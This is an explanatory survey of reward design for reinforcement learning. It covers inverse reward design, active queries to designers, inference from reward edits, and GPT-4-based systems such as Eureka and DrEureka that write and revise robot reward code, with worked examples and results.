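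*Active Inverse Reward Design* relaxes the restriction to linear rewards. It requires only a prior over true rewards and a practical way to approximate the posterior. This allows a much richer set of candidates, but the true reward still has to be among them or close to one of them. No set of Markov rewards will be rich enough if the designer wants something that no Markov reward can express.

A richer prior can also make a cautious robot less useful, because when more rewards fit the training behaviour, any given new action is more likely to look dangerous under at least one of them. With a narrow prior, the robot may instead be confident about something it cannot represent. Hadfield-Menell studies a related problem, in which a robot learns preferences from a person's orders, and shows that the robot can keep making mistakes indefinitely if its model leaves out something the person cares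 about.

### When designers make systematic mistakes

The likelihood formula allows for designers' mistakes but assumes that they are more or less random and that worse ones are less common. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose human studies and models of biased errors as next steps.

Booth and colleagues' results suggest that the limit matters. Many of their participants made the mistake of scoring each state by itself, and one of the resulting rewards made it optimal to drink forever. If a robot found that policy in training and assumed its designer was highly reliable, it would infer that the designer wanted it to keep drinking. Another reward from the same person might not help, because it could contain the same mistake.

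Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, model where such mistakes come from. They describe what a user wants as a set of expectations about how often the agent should visit certain states, such as never entering one state and sometimes reaching another. The user chooses a reward that they believe will meet these expectations. The reward can fail because the user misunderstands the environment, mispredicts the policy the reward will lead to, or misjudges whether that policy meets the expectations.

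Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that there may be no single true reward to infer when a user misunderstands the environment. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, and the user has confused the two. The user will accept only a reward that favours the switch they believe is safe, but that switch actually leads to the unsafe state, so no reward is both acceptable to the user and correct in the real environment. They conclude that this rules out inverse reward design, which looks for one reward that fits both the intended and the actual environment.

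The example depends on the paper's rewards being functions of only the current state and action. Because the agent cannot act after it reaches an end state, such a reward has to favour pressing a particular switch. If the reward could also depend on the next state, the user could reward reaching the safe one. That reward would work in both environments, even if the user confused the switches. The example is a problem for some kinds of reward, but it doesn't rule out inverse reward design in general.

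Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring the user's expectations instead, since "reach the safe state" means the same thing whichever switch leads there. Their algorithm uses linear programs to find which expectations could explain the reward, and narrows them down with questions to the user. It assumes that the user correctly predicts the best policies in the environment as they understand it. It can therefore handle a user who is confused about the switches, but not one who misjudges which policy their own reward would favour, as Booth and colleagues' participants often did.

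## Can the designer's later edits and answers sharpen that inference?

A single written reward leaves some weights undetermined, such as the weight on lava when the training map has no lava. Designers usually revise the reward and try it on new maps, and they can also answer questions about it. Each revision or answer is further evidence of what they want. The program finds where the plausible true rewards still differ and asks the designer about those differences. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its posterior with the answer, and can ask again.

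The simplest way to combine several replies is to treat each one as an independent observation. This works well when the replies are independent, but successive drafts of one reward are not.

### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually look for one reward that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets the designer write a separate proxy $\tilde{w}_i$ for each environment $\tilde{M}_i$ instead. The program then combines them:

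$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, \tilde{M}_i)$$

Each factor in the product is the designer model from inverse reward design. Multiplying these factors assumes that the proxies are conditionally independent given the true reward, meaning that once the true reward is known, seeing one proxy does not help predict another.

The proxies don't have to agree or use the same scale, because the program uses only the behaviour each one leads to. Suppose the robot takes three extra steps to avoid a grass cell on one map. On another, two routes are the same length, and the robot crosses two grass cells rather than one lava cell. If the designer is reliable, a grass cell is at least as bad as three steps, and a lava cell is at least as bad as two grass cells. A lava cell is therefore at least as bad as six steps, although neither map compares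 lava with extra steps directly.

The researchers tested this in two studies with people recruited online. In one, 30 participants used sliders to set the weights for five gridworlds. In the other, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Everyone designed rewards both separately and jointly. They saw the trajectory that a hidden true reward produced and tried to reproduce it. The researchers then measured regret in new environments, which is the true reward the robot lost compared with the best possible behaviour. On average across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret than joint design.

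Part of that gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task. To check, the researchers applied inverse reward design to the jointly written rewards. This reduced regret, but separate design still did significantly better.

In follow-up gridworld studies with five terrains, separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of them. It did about as well as joint design when each map contained all five, because the designer still had to balance everything at once, and when each contained only two, because the trade-offs were trivial. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

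The program also learned less from easy maps. If many rewards produce the desired route, the designer quickly finds one, but that reward could be far from the true one.

In all these studies, participants could see exactly which behaviour to aim for. A real designer may have the wrong behaviour in mind and could carry the same mistake into every environment.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

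*Active Inverse Reward Design* gets more information from a single environment. Its example is a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight). Her first reward penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. After she adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she thinks the reward is finished. But it doesn't penalise red-eyes, and the program later buys one. Passive inference can't prevent this, because the finished reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best one available.

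In the active method, Alice sees a short list of rewards, called a query, and chooses the best. In the example, one reward leads to a $6 red-eye and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither leads to the $7 flight. Alice chooses the reward that leads to the daytime flight. If the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding a red-eye is worth at least $2 to her.

A designer repeatedly asked to choose from a list of every possible reward would keep giving the same answer. With five proxies that lead to different behaviour, a perfectly reliable designer's choice from the full list has only five possible outcomes, whereas a series of two-way choices can reveal which of 120 possible rankings is theirs. With a short list, the program also knows which alternatives the designer considered, and the normaliser has only a few terms.

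The program chooses the query with the highest expected information gain:

$$H[\tilde{w} \mid \text{query}] - \mathbb{E}_{w^*}\big[H[\tilde{w} \mid \text{query}, w^*]\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the designer will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the true reward, only because the designer's answers are unreliable.

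For example, suppose two candidates for the true reward are equally likely. For one query, the designer would pick the first option 90% of the time under one candidate and 10% under the other. Both answers are equally likely overall, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0.47 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.53 bits. For another query, the two options are equally good under both candidates. The answer is just as unpredictable, but both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

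Choosing the best list of five from a pool of 100 rewards would mean comparing about 75 million lists. The program instead adds one reward at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. In the experiments, this worked as well as a search over 10,000 random lists.

The program can also ask the designer to set the weights of one or a few features while it holds the others at values that make the answer informative.

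The researchers tested the method with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing flights and moving around a gridworld among objects to approach or avoid. The program asked 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers measured regret in 100 new ones. Even short lists chosen at random beat passive inference after as few as five questions, although the program learned more from longer lists at first. The passive method also received 20 replies, so the advantage came from the kind of question. Choosing lists for their information did substantially better than choosing them at random. The paper shows these gains only in charts, without percentages.

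The simulated designers answered according to the same formula and reliability that the program assumed, and long lists were no harder for them than short ones. Real people may answer differently and find long lists harder. Like passive inference, the method can't learn the weight of something absent from the training environment, such as lava.

### Choosing the next environment

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the program chooses an environment instead. The designer writes a reward for the first environment. The program then looks for another environment where the designer's next reward would be most informative, and the designer revises the reward to work there too.

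The program tends to find failures even though it doesn't search for them directly. It can learn only from environments where the plausible rewards recommend different behaviour, and there the current reward has a good chance of being wrong. The designer can therefore discover the problem during development instead of after deployment. If the revision needs a new feature, such as a penalty for lava, the program adds it and recalculates the posterior from all the rewards so far. However, it can only propose environments that its simulator can produce.

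He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane of a road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weighted features, and the program chose from about 274,000 layouts. With simulated designers, its choices led to significantly lower regret than random layouts or the most crowded ones. The designers' reliability, measured by $\beta$, was at most a tenth of what the program assumed, so the result doesn't depend on the program assuming the exact value.

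Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. The researchers counted how often the car broke seven rules, such as those against collisions and speeding. Rewards designed with the program's layouts led to the fewest violations. In several of the layouts that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car narrowly missed another vehicle but broke no rule, so a program that searched only for rule violations would have overlooked those layouts.

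Each proposal took about four minutes because the program had to plan a trajectory for each of 500 plausible rewards in each of 64 layouts. That is manageable with a fast planner, but He and Dragan leave open how to combine the method efficiently with reinforcement learning, where every plan would need its own training run.

### When one draft corrects another

He and Dragan also let designers write a separate reward for each new environment. But in the version closest to ordinary practice, the designer keeps revising one reward so that it works in every environment encountered so far. The program multiplies the likelihoods of these revisions, on the explicit assumption that each is independent of the earlier ones.

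This counts some evidence more than once. After five rounds, the calculation has counted the first environment five times, even if the designer never reconsidered the parts of the reward that matter in that environment.

Shared mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a designer misunderstands the task in a way that affects every draft. The odds that a term is right are then 4 to 1, however many drafts contain it. A program that treats four drafts as independent calculates odds of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1. The probability it assigns to the term being right rises from 80% to 99.6%, although the extra drafts add no new information.

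An ordinary editing history also contains drafts that the designer rejected. Alice's first reward picked the $6 flight, and she changed it because she disliked the result. Suppose the program treats both drafts as independent attempts to get the behaviour she wanted. Ignoring red-eyes, with $\beta = 1$ and only these two flights to choose from, it calculates:

| Possible true reward | Probability of first draft ($6, one stop) | Probability of second draft ($7, nonstop) | Product |
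|---|---|---|---|
| Alice doesn't mind stops | 73% | 27% | 19.7% |
| A stop is as bad as paying $5 more | 1.8% | 98% | 1.8% |

If the two possibilities started out equally likely, the second draft alone would give a 78% probability that Alice minds stops, but the program now assigns a probability of about 92% to her not minding them. He and Dragan's method avoids this error because it counts each reward only in environments where the designer was trying to make it work before moving on. A program that only read the saved versions of a reward would make the error.

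A more sensible reading is that Alice compared two behaviours and preferred the second. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options. When a person improves a robot's trajectory, for example, the options are the old trajectory and the new one. The same model could apply to an edited reward if the program were given the behaviours the designer had compared. But several edits may still depend on one another, and Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining feedback also assumes that the pieces of feedback are conditionally independent.

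*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption for people who correct robots by pushing them. In the main experiment, two robot arms carried a bag of groceries towards the wrong place. A person could push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezed or stretched the bag and the next one restored its shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests the person doesn't care about the bag.

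Their method scores the whole sequence of pushes under each possible reward. It adds up the value of the trajectory after each push, giving earlier trajectories less weight, and subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. It then compares the total with the best possible total for a sequence of the same length. In a task where no single push could fix everything, with nine participants and three possible rewards, the method identified the right reward 82% of the time. Treating each push as independent gave 31%, about the same as guessing, and using only the final trajectory gave 53%. In a simpler simulation with one robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the whole sequence.

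Reward edits can have the same structure. A designer might raise a speed bonus, see the car start to swerve, and then raise the penalty for steering. But a limited search found no proposed or tested model of edits to a written reward. The results for physical corrections suggest that such a model would be worth building, though they don't show how well it would work.

### What the designer left unchanged

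A model of edits would also have to account for the terms the designer didn't change. If Alice changes the penalty for stops three times and never changes the price term, she may be satisfied with it, or she may not have thought about it. Jeon and colleagues discuss a related kind of evidence, which they call meta-choice. A person who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it, and that decision may reveal something about what they want.

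Such inferences depend on knowing which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging. In the paper's gridworld simulations, the worst errors occurred when the person had only poor options and the robot wrongly assumed that better ones were available. In one case, the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of what they actually wanted.

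These experiments used demonstrations, but the same error could occur with edits. If a designer watches one video of a crash and changes the crash penalty, a program that assumes they reviewed every term will treat the other terms as approved. To avoid this, the program would need a record of which behaviours the designer watched and which terms they considered, and the saved versions of a reward don't include that information.

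In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) have the program edit the reward, so there are no designer edits to interpret. A person compares trajectories from the policy trained on the current reward with trajectories from a reference policy, and the program learns a correction to add to the designer's original reward. The method keeps the correction close to zero for pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. For pairs it ranks wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's.

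In each round, the method fits the correction to all the comparisons so far, so earlier versions of the reward never count as evidence. It therefore leaves parts of the reward alone when comparisons support them, rather than because nobody has changed them. In tests with simulated preferences on benchmarks designed to produce reward hacking, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

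## How does Eureka use a language model to revise rewards?

In most reward design loops, a person looks at the training results and decides what to change. Eureka uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to do this instead. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write rewards as Python programs, trained a policy on each one, and sent the results back for GPT-4 to revise the best program. They never retrained GPT-4, so its only information about earlier attempts was the text in its prompt.

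### Writing the first candidates

The first prompt contains a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. This code gives GPT-4 the names of the variables it can use, such as the positions of the fingertips or the speed of the torso. A script extracts this code and leaves out the reference reward and most of the simulator, which keeps the prompt short.

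The rest of the prompt is general advice that stays the same for every task. The program has to return each term of the reward separately as well as the total. If it puts a term through an exponential, it has to give that term its own temperature, a number that sets how sharply the exponential rises or falls. (This has nothing to do with the temperature of an entropy bonus.)

Some of the programs GPT-4 writes crash, but this is a minor problem because it writes 16 independently. Even if each program had a 70% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is about 0.3%. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, the first round produced at least one program that ran.

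Eureka then uses PPO to train one policy on each working program. Training runs in Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses graphics processors and can speed up training by as much as a thousandfold. Eureka measures each policy's fitness with the benchmark's own success measure and picks the program whose policy has the highest fitness. In the next round, GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of that program.

The prompt keeps only the best reward from the latest round and the feedback on it, so GPT-4 has no record of a change that failed two rounds ago and may try it again. Eureka stores the best reward of the whole search separately, so a bad round doesn't erase it. But the next round still builds on the best reward from the bad round.

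One search generates 80 candidate rewards over five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches for each task, because a search that always revises the best reward so far can get stuck. Together, the five searches train up to 400 policies per task. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

### Reward reflection

To help GPT-4 see which terms need changing, Eureka adds a reward reflection, a text summary of the training run. It lists the value of every reward term at regular intervals (ten in the published logs), next to the fitness and the length of the episodes, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. An ordinary script produces these lists. The interpretation is left to GPT-4, with three pieces of advice:

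| Pattern in the training record | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Success stays near zero | Rewrite the whole reward |
| A term hardly changes | Change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or drop it |
| A term is much larger than the others | Rescale it |

The published logs for the running humanoid show GPT-4 following this advice. In one round, GPT-4 dropped a term that had been zero throughout training. In the next, the speed term had climbed from about 1 to 204 while the posture term stayed near 3.3. The speed term was the exponential of the speed, so at 5 metres per second it came to $e^5$, or about 148. GPT-4 divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, which brings the term down to about 2.7 at that speed. It also adjusted the posture term and added a penalty for large actions. The fitness, which here is forward speed, rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

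The advice can also mislead. In another log, a simulated five-fingered hand called the Shadow Hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The number of targets it reached in a row rose steadily from 0 to almost 9, but the reward for rotation stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 after the first reading, which made it look like a term that PPO can't optimise. The environment sets a new target as soon as the hand reaches the old one, so the average rotation reward can stay level while the policy keeps improving. GPT-4 left the term unchanged, which was probably right, judging by the fitness figures in the same summary.

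### One revision, line by line

Ma and colleagues use a reward for turning an object in the hand to illustrate the kinds of edit GPT-4 makes. In the table, $d$ is the difference between the object's orientation and the target orientation, $x$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and $\omega$ is how fast the object spins.

| Part of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | $e^{-20d}$ | $e^{-30d}$ |
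| Fingertip distance | $x$ | $e^{-10x}$ |
| Spin penalty | none | $e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$ if $\omega > 0.5$, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × penalty |

The first edit changes a temperature from 20 to 30, which makes the rotation reward favor orientations near the target more strongly. An object 10° from the target earned 3.7 times as much as one 60° away before the edit, and earns about 7 times as much after it. This edit could be a response to a rotation term that levels off early in training, since the advice for a flat term is to try a different temperature.

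The second edit changes the form of the distance term. The old version added the distance itself to the reward, so the policy got more reward by keeping its fingers away from the object. The new version gives 1 when a fingertip is at the object's position and about 0.37 when it is 10 cm away. In the reflection, the old mistake would appear as a distance term that stayed high or rose while success stayed low. GPT-4 might also make this edit just to put the two terms on a similar scale.

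The third edit adds a penalty on angular velocity. The reflection contains figures only for existing terms, so the evidence for a new term has to be indirect. In the Shadow Hand log, episode lengths varied. GPT-4's reply described this as a possible sign of inconsistent behaviour and proposed the penalty to make the spinning more stable.

But above the threshold, the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, which is nearly the opposite of what its name suggests. It is close to 1 just above the threshold of $\omega = 0.5$, 0.08 at $\omega = 1$, and below 0.001 at $\omega = 2$, so a fast spin barely reduces the reward. The penalty in the Shadow Hand log has the same flaw, with different numbers, although GPT-4's explanation describes it as a penalty for large angular velocities.

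The fitness in that log still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka selects rewards by fitness alone and never checks whether a term does what its comment describes, so a mistaken term can remain if the policy does well anyway. The rise may also be partly due to chance, because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search and picks the best of up to 16. If 16 rewards were equally good and their scores varied only by normally distributed noise, the highest score would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average.

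### A search without gradients

Ma and colleagues present Eureka as a way of solving the optimal reward problem. The candidate set $\mathcal{R}$ contains every program GPT-4 could write using the environment's variables. The learner $\mathcal{A}$ is PPO with fixed settings. The search can use the fitness $F$ only by training a policy and scoring it.

Like genetic programming, Eureka searches without gradients, can change a reward's form, and needs at least one training run per candidate. But genetic programming makes its changes largely at random, while GPT-4 can use the code, the task description and the training record to choose changes that are more likely to help.

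The search has no guarantee of reaching even a local optimum. It also estimates each reward's average fitness from a single training run.

The best reward depends on the algorithm that learns from it, including when Eureka writes the reward. Ma and colleagues cite Booth and colleagues on this point as a reason for reward reflection, because the record of each reward term shows how well the algorithm in use is optimising it. This helps GPT-4 adapt the reward to that algorithm, but it doesn't make the reward suitable for other algorithms. Ma and colleagues used one algorithm throughout and one simulator in all but one experiment. That experiment used a humanoid in MuJoCo, where Eureka's reward led to a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written reward.

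Eureka also needs a fitness function that it can query repeatedly. If nobody can write one, a person can watch the policy and type comments to replace the reflection.

### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 types of robot. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 came from the Bidexterous Manipulation benchmark, where two Shadow Hands do things like open a bottle or throw an object to each other. Both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, the cut-off date for GPT-4's training data, so that data is unlikely to contain much about them.

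The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the reference rewards used for comparison. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed these rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

The 83% seems to include ties. In the results section, Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

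The 52% depends on how the paper normalises scores. Fitness has different units in different tasks, so Ma and colleagues used this formula:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

"Method" is the fitness of policies trained on the reward being tested, "Human" is the fitness with the reference reward, and "Sparse" is the fitness with $F$ itself as the reward. Suppose training on $F$ gives a fitness of 2, the reference reward gives 6 and Eureka's reward gives 8. Eureka then scores 6/4, or 1.5, because its reward improved on the sparse reward by 1.5 times as much as the reference reward did. The robot's raw fitness is only a third higher than with the reference reward, not 50% higher.

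The score becomes very large when the human reward is barely better than the sparse one. If the sparse reward got 5.0, the human reward 5.1 and Eureka's 6.1, Eureka would score 11. One of its rewards for opening a cabinet door scored 11.98. To limit the effect of such cases, Ma and colleagues restricted each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit makes the average more conservative, but the lower limit helps Eureka, because a reward that did much worse than the sparse one counts the same as one that only equalled it.

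The training settings favoured the human rewards. The benchmarks' developers had tuned the PPO settings for each task to work well with those rewards, and Ma and colleagues didn't change the settings. They suggest this may be why training on Eureka's rewards was less smooth on average.

Other features of the design favoured Eureka. Its searches used those same PPO settings and selected rewards by the same fitness measure as the final comparison. According to an appendix, the main results also use the best of the five searches for each task, so a user who runs one search should expect a lower score. However, the final figures come from five new training runs per reward, so a reward selected because of one lucky run would lose that advantage.

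Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with Language to Rewards, an earlier system in which a language model chooses among predefined reward terms and sets their parameters. They built many of these terms from the human-written rewards, which helped the earlier system. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks with complicated robots. It was already behind after Eureka's first round, when each system had tried 16 rewards. So part of Eureka's advantage comes from letting the language model write arbitrary reward code, even before any revision.

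Most of Eureka's rewards for the Isaac Gym tasks correlated only weakly with the human rewards, and a few that did better than the human rewards correlated negatively with them. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 was simply reproducing the human rewards. They are weaker evidence that Eureka's rewards embody different ideas about the task, because Ma and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures only how close a relationship is to a straight line. The cabinet reward, for example, includes $e^{20y}$, where $y$ is how far the drawer is open. This term is 1 for a closed drawer and about 2,400 at the opening that counts as success, while the other two terms never exceed 1. A reward proportional to $y$ would also encourage opening the drawer, but could correlate only weakly with this one.

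### What each part contributes

To test whether revision helps, Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32. Both versions produced 32 candidates, but the language model could use earlier results to write later candidates only in the two-round version. Two rounds did better on both benchmarks. This is evidence that a second round helps, but it doesn't show how much the remaining three rounds add for the extra computation they require.

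They also removed the reflection, so GPT-4 received data on how the fitness changed during training but not the values of the separate reward terms. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops for more complicated robots. They averaged the five searches instead of taking the best one, so this figure is a better estimate of the loss in a typical search.

Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but the resulting rewards still matched or beat the human-written ones on most Isaac Gym tasks. The Eureka team ran all these tests itself, on tasks it chose. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has since tested several of the components independently.

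### Starting from a human reward

Designers often already have a reward they want to improve. Eureka can use it in place of the first round's winner. Ma and colleagues tried this on several two-handed tasks, including some with good human rewards and some with poor ones. On every task, the result was better than both the human reward and the reward Eureka had found from scratch.

One task was to pick up a kettle and a bucket and pour from the kettle into the bucket. The human-written reward penalised the distance between the fingers and the two handles. Once both hands were close enough, it added a bonus of $0.5 - 2z$, where $z$ is the distance between the spout and the bucket in metres. This bonus is negative if the spout is more than 25 cm from the bucket, so a policy could lose reward by bringing both hands close to the handles. In the training record, the left hand's total finger distance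 mostly stayed between 0.8 and 0.9, just outside the limit of 0.7 that triggers the bonus, which is consistent with the policy avoiding this loss.

GPT-4 changed the bonus to $1 - 2z$, which is positive up to 50 cm, and multiplied it by 5. It also greatly reduced the penalties for finger distance. The paper gives a success rate of 11% for the human reward and 91% for Eureka's. GPT-4's reply mentioned only that the bonus was small and success was near zero, so it may have fixed the problem without identifying it.

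Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at choosing which variables belong in a reward but worse at combining them. The kettle example fits this idea because GPT-4 kept all the human designer's variables and changed only the formula.

### Pen spinning

The paper's best-known result is a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen between its fingers, which Ma and colleagues describe as the first demonstration of its kind. They define a spin as a fixed series of pen positions. When the pen is close enough to one position, the next becomes the target, and a cycle is complete once the pen has reached them all in a row.

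The policy learned to spin a pen through curriculum learning, in which an agent practises an easier task before a harder one. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations, and the policy trained on that reward. The policy then continued training with the same reward, but with targets that followed the sequence of orientations in a spin. After this second stage, it could spin the pen for many cycles in a row.

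The policy from the first stage couldn't complete a single cycle of the spin, and neither could a policy trained on the spin from the start. The first stage probably helps because a hand that can't yet control the pen will rarely get past the first few positions of a spin, so it gets little practice on the rest. Random targets let it practise turning the pen in every direction.

All three cases used the same reward, so the comparison shows that the curriculum mattered but not how much of the success came from Eureka. Testing that would require training a policy on a human-written reward in the same two stages. Eureka contributed the reward, while people designed the curriculum and the series of positions.

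### From simulation to a real robot

A policy that scores well in a simulator can fail on real hardware, because the simulator's physics is approximate and the fitness function may ignore wear and danger. Eureka can make this worse by selecting for score. A simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to discard rewards with safety terms.

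*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) made two changes to deal with this. The new prompt asked for safe and smooth movement. For the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, the prompt specified a steady torso at a height of 0.34 m and legs that avoid their joint limits. GPT-4 wrote a reward that multiplies five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. A policy that runs at the right speed but exceeds a joint limit therefore receives no reward at that step.

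The other change is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy learns to cope with differences. The method tests the policy from the reward search by changing one property at a time, such as friction or gravity, to find how far each can change before the policy fails. GPT-4 then chooses which properties to vary and their ranges within those limits. It wrote 16 such configurations, and the researchers tested the resulting policies on the real robot, on a 5-metre track with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

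| Training set-up | Speed on the track (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Human-written reward and randomisation | 1.32 |
| Original Eureka | 0.00 |
| DrEureka's reward without randomisation | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best configuration | 1.83 |

The policy from the original Eureka couldn't walk at all. Most of the improvement came from the new reward, since it brought the robot to 1.21 metres per second before any randomisation. Across several kinds of ground, DrEureka's policies were 34% faster than those from the human-designed set-up and went 20% further.

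On the track, the average is a fairer comparison than the best configuration, because the researchers had to try all 16 on the robot to find the best one. The gap between the best and the average was larger in a second task, turning a cube in a robot hand. In 20 seconds, the best policy turned the cube nearly three times as far as the human-designed policy. The average policy turned it about 1.4 times as far but dropped it after 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

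Ma and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot to walk on top of a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward to copy or compare with. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on for about 15 seconds on average, with a loose strap in case it fell. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes. The simulator treated the ball as rigid, although the real one was soft and bouncy.

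## Who judges the behaviour when there is no score?

For many tasks, nobody has the fitness function that Eureka needs. A person can see at a glance whether a four-legged robot is trotting, but writing a program to detect a trot is much harder. For *ROOT*, the researchers needed such a program to check their results. Their trot score multiplies four measures: whether the robot stays up, how well it keeps to the commanded speed, whether diagonally opposite legs touch the ground together, and how smoothly it moves. For other gaits, they counted a foot as touching the ground when it was less than 5 cm above it, with a fallback rule for when this detected too few contacts.

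Even then, the program's scores could differ from human viewers' preferences. When a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl sideways like a crab or creep like a spider, people tended to prefer ROOT's policies, although some other methods' policies had scored higher on leg contacts.

In other tasks, the fitness function measures only part of what the designer wants. Eureka scores the running humanoid on forward speed, which ignores how it runs. A success test for delivering a package may check only where the package ends up, so a robot that throws the package can still pass.

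Someone or something else then has to judge the behaviour. The main options differ in how much they can contribute to the next reward:

| Judge | Observes | Returns | Effect on the next reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who comments | Video of one policy | A description of what is wrong | A language model edits the reward to fix the fault |
| Person who compares | Videos of two policies | Which is better | Determines which reward to keep, but not what to change |
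| Vision-language model | Video frames, often with simulator data | A rating, a choice or written notes | Ratings select a reward, and notes guide the edits |

### Comments from a person

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on the running humanoid, replacing the reward reflection with a person's comments. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, so there was nothing to rank.

The published conversation covers five versions of the reward. The second rewarded speed, an upright torso and alternating legs. The person replied that the legs did alternate but the torso was very low, like a duck walking. GPT-4 then doubled the weight on the upright torso, added a reward for height, and cancelled the speed reward at any step when the torso was below a height of 1.0.

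The next policy hopped on one foot. GPT-4 responded by adding penalties for uneven leg use and fast rotation, but it also removed the low-torso penalty and the height reward. The person asked for the low-torso penalty back, and the fifth version restored it.

Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that people without expertise could give them. But the last comment was about a penalty missing from the code. Someone who watched only the videos would have needed another training run to notice the problem, and would have noticed it only if the duck walk returned.

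Comments on behaviour can also leave coding mistakes in place. The penalty for uneven leg use, still present in the fifth version, was $|a + b - 1|$, where $a$ and $b$ are two joint readings. It is zero when both readings are 0.5, but also when one is 1 and the other is 0, so it doesn't measure whether the legs do equal work.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of the policy trained with comments and one of the best policy from the original Eureka. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. The result suggests that the students cared about something besides forward speed. However, they all compared the same two policies, so the study can't show how often comments would lead to a better one.

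Text2Reward, another system that turns instructions into executable reward code, also has an interactive version that uses a person's comments. This kind of feedback needs few training runs, because each comment points to a particular fault. But the person has to wait for every run to finish, and the method can't fix faults the person doesn't notice.

### Comparisons between videos

It is easier to say which of two videos looks better than to explain what is wrong with either. REvolve has people compare videos of trained policies and turns their preferences into ratings. These ratings serve as fitness scores in an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of rewards and produces new ones from the best.

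The rating system used for chess players shows how this can work. Each policy $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the predicted probability that a viewer prefers policy A to policy B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

After each comparison, the winner gains $K(1 - P)$ points and the loser loses the same number, where $P$ is the winner's chance of winning according to the formula. With $K = 32$, a policy that beats an equally rated one gains 16 points. If it beats a policy rated 200 points higher, it gains about 24 points, because its predicted chance of winning was only 24%.

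With ratings, people don't have to compare every pair of policies. A search with 80 candidate policies has 3,160 possible pairs, but if each policy appears in ten comparisons, people need to make only 400. At 30 seconds each, that still takes more than three hours of watching videos.

These ratings are relative, so the top policy may still be bad. A preference also contains no explanation. If viewers prefer one humanoid to another, the language model can build on the reward that produced it, but isn't told whether they liked the posture, speed or steadiness.

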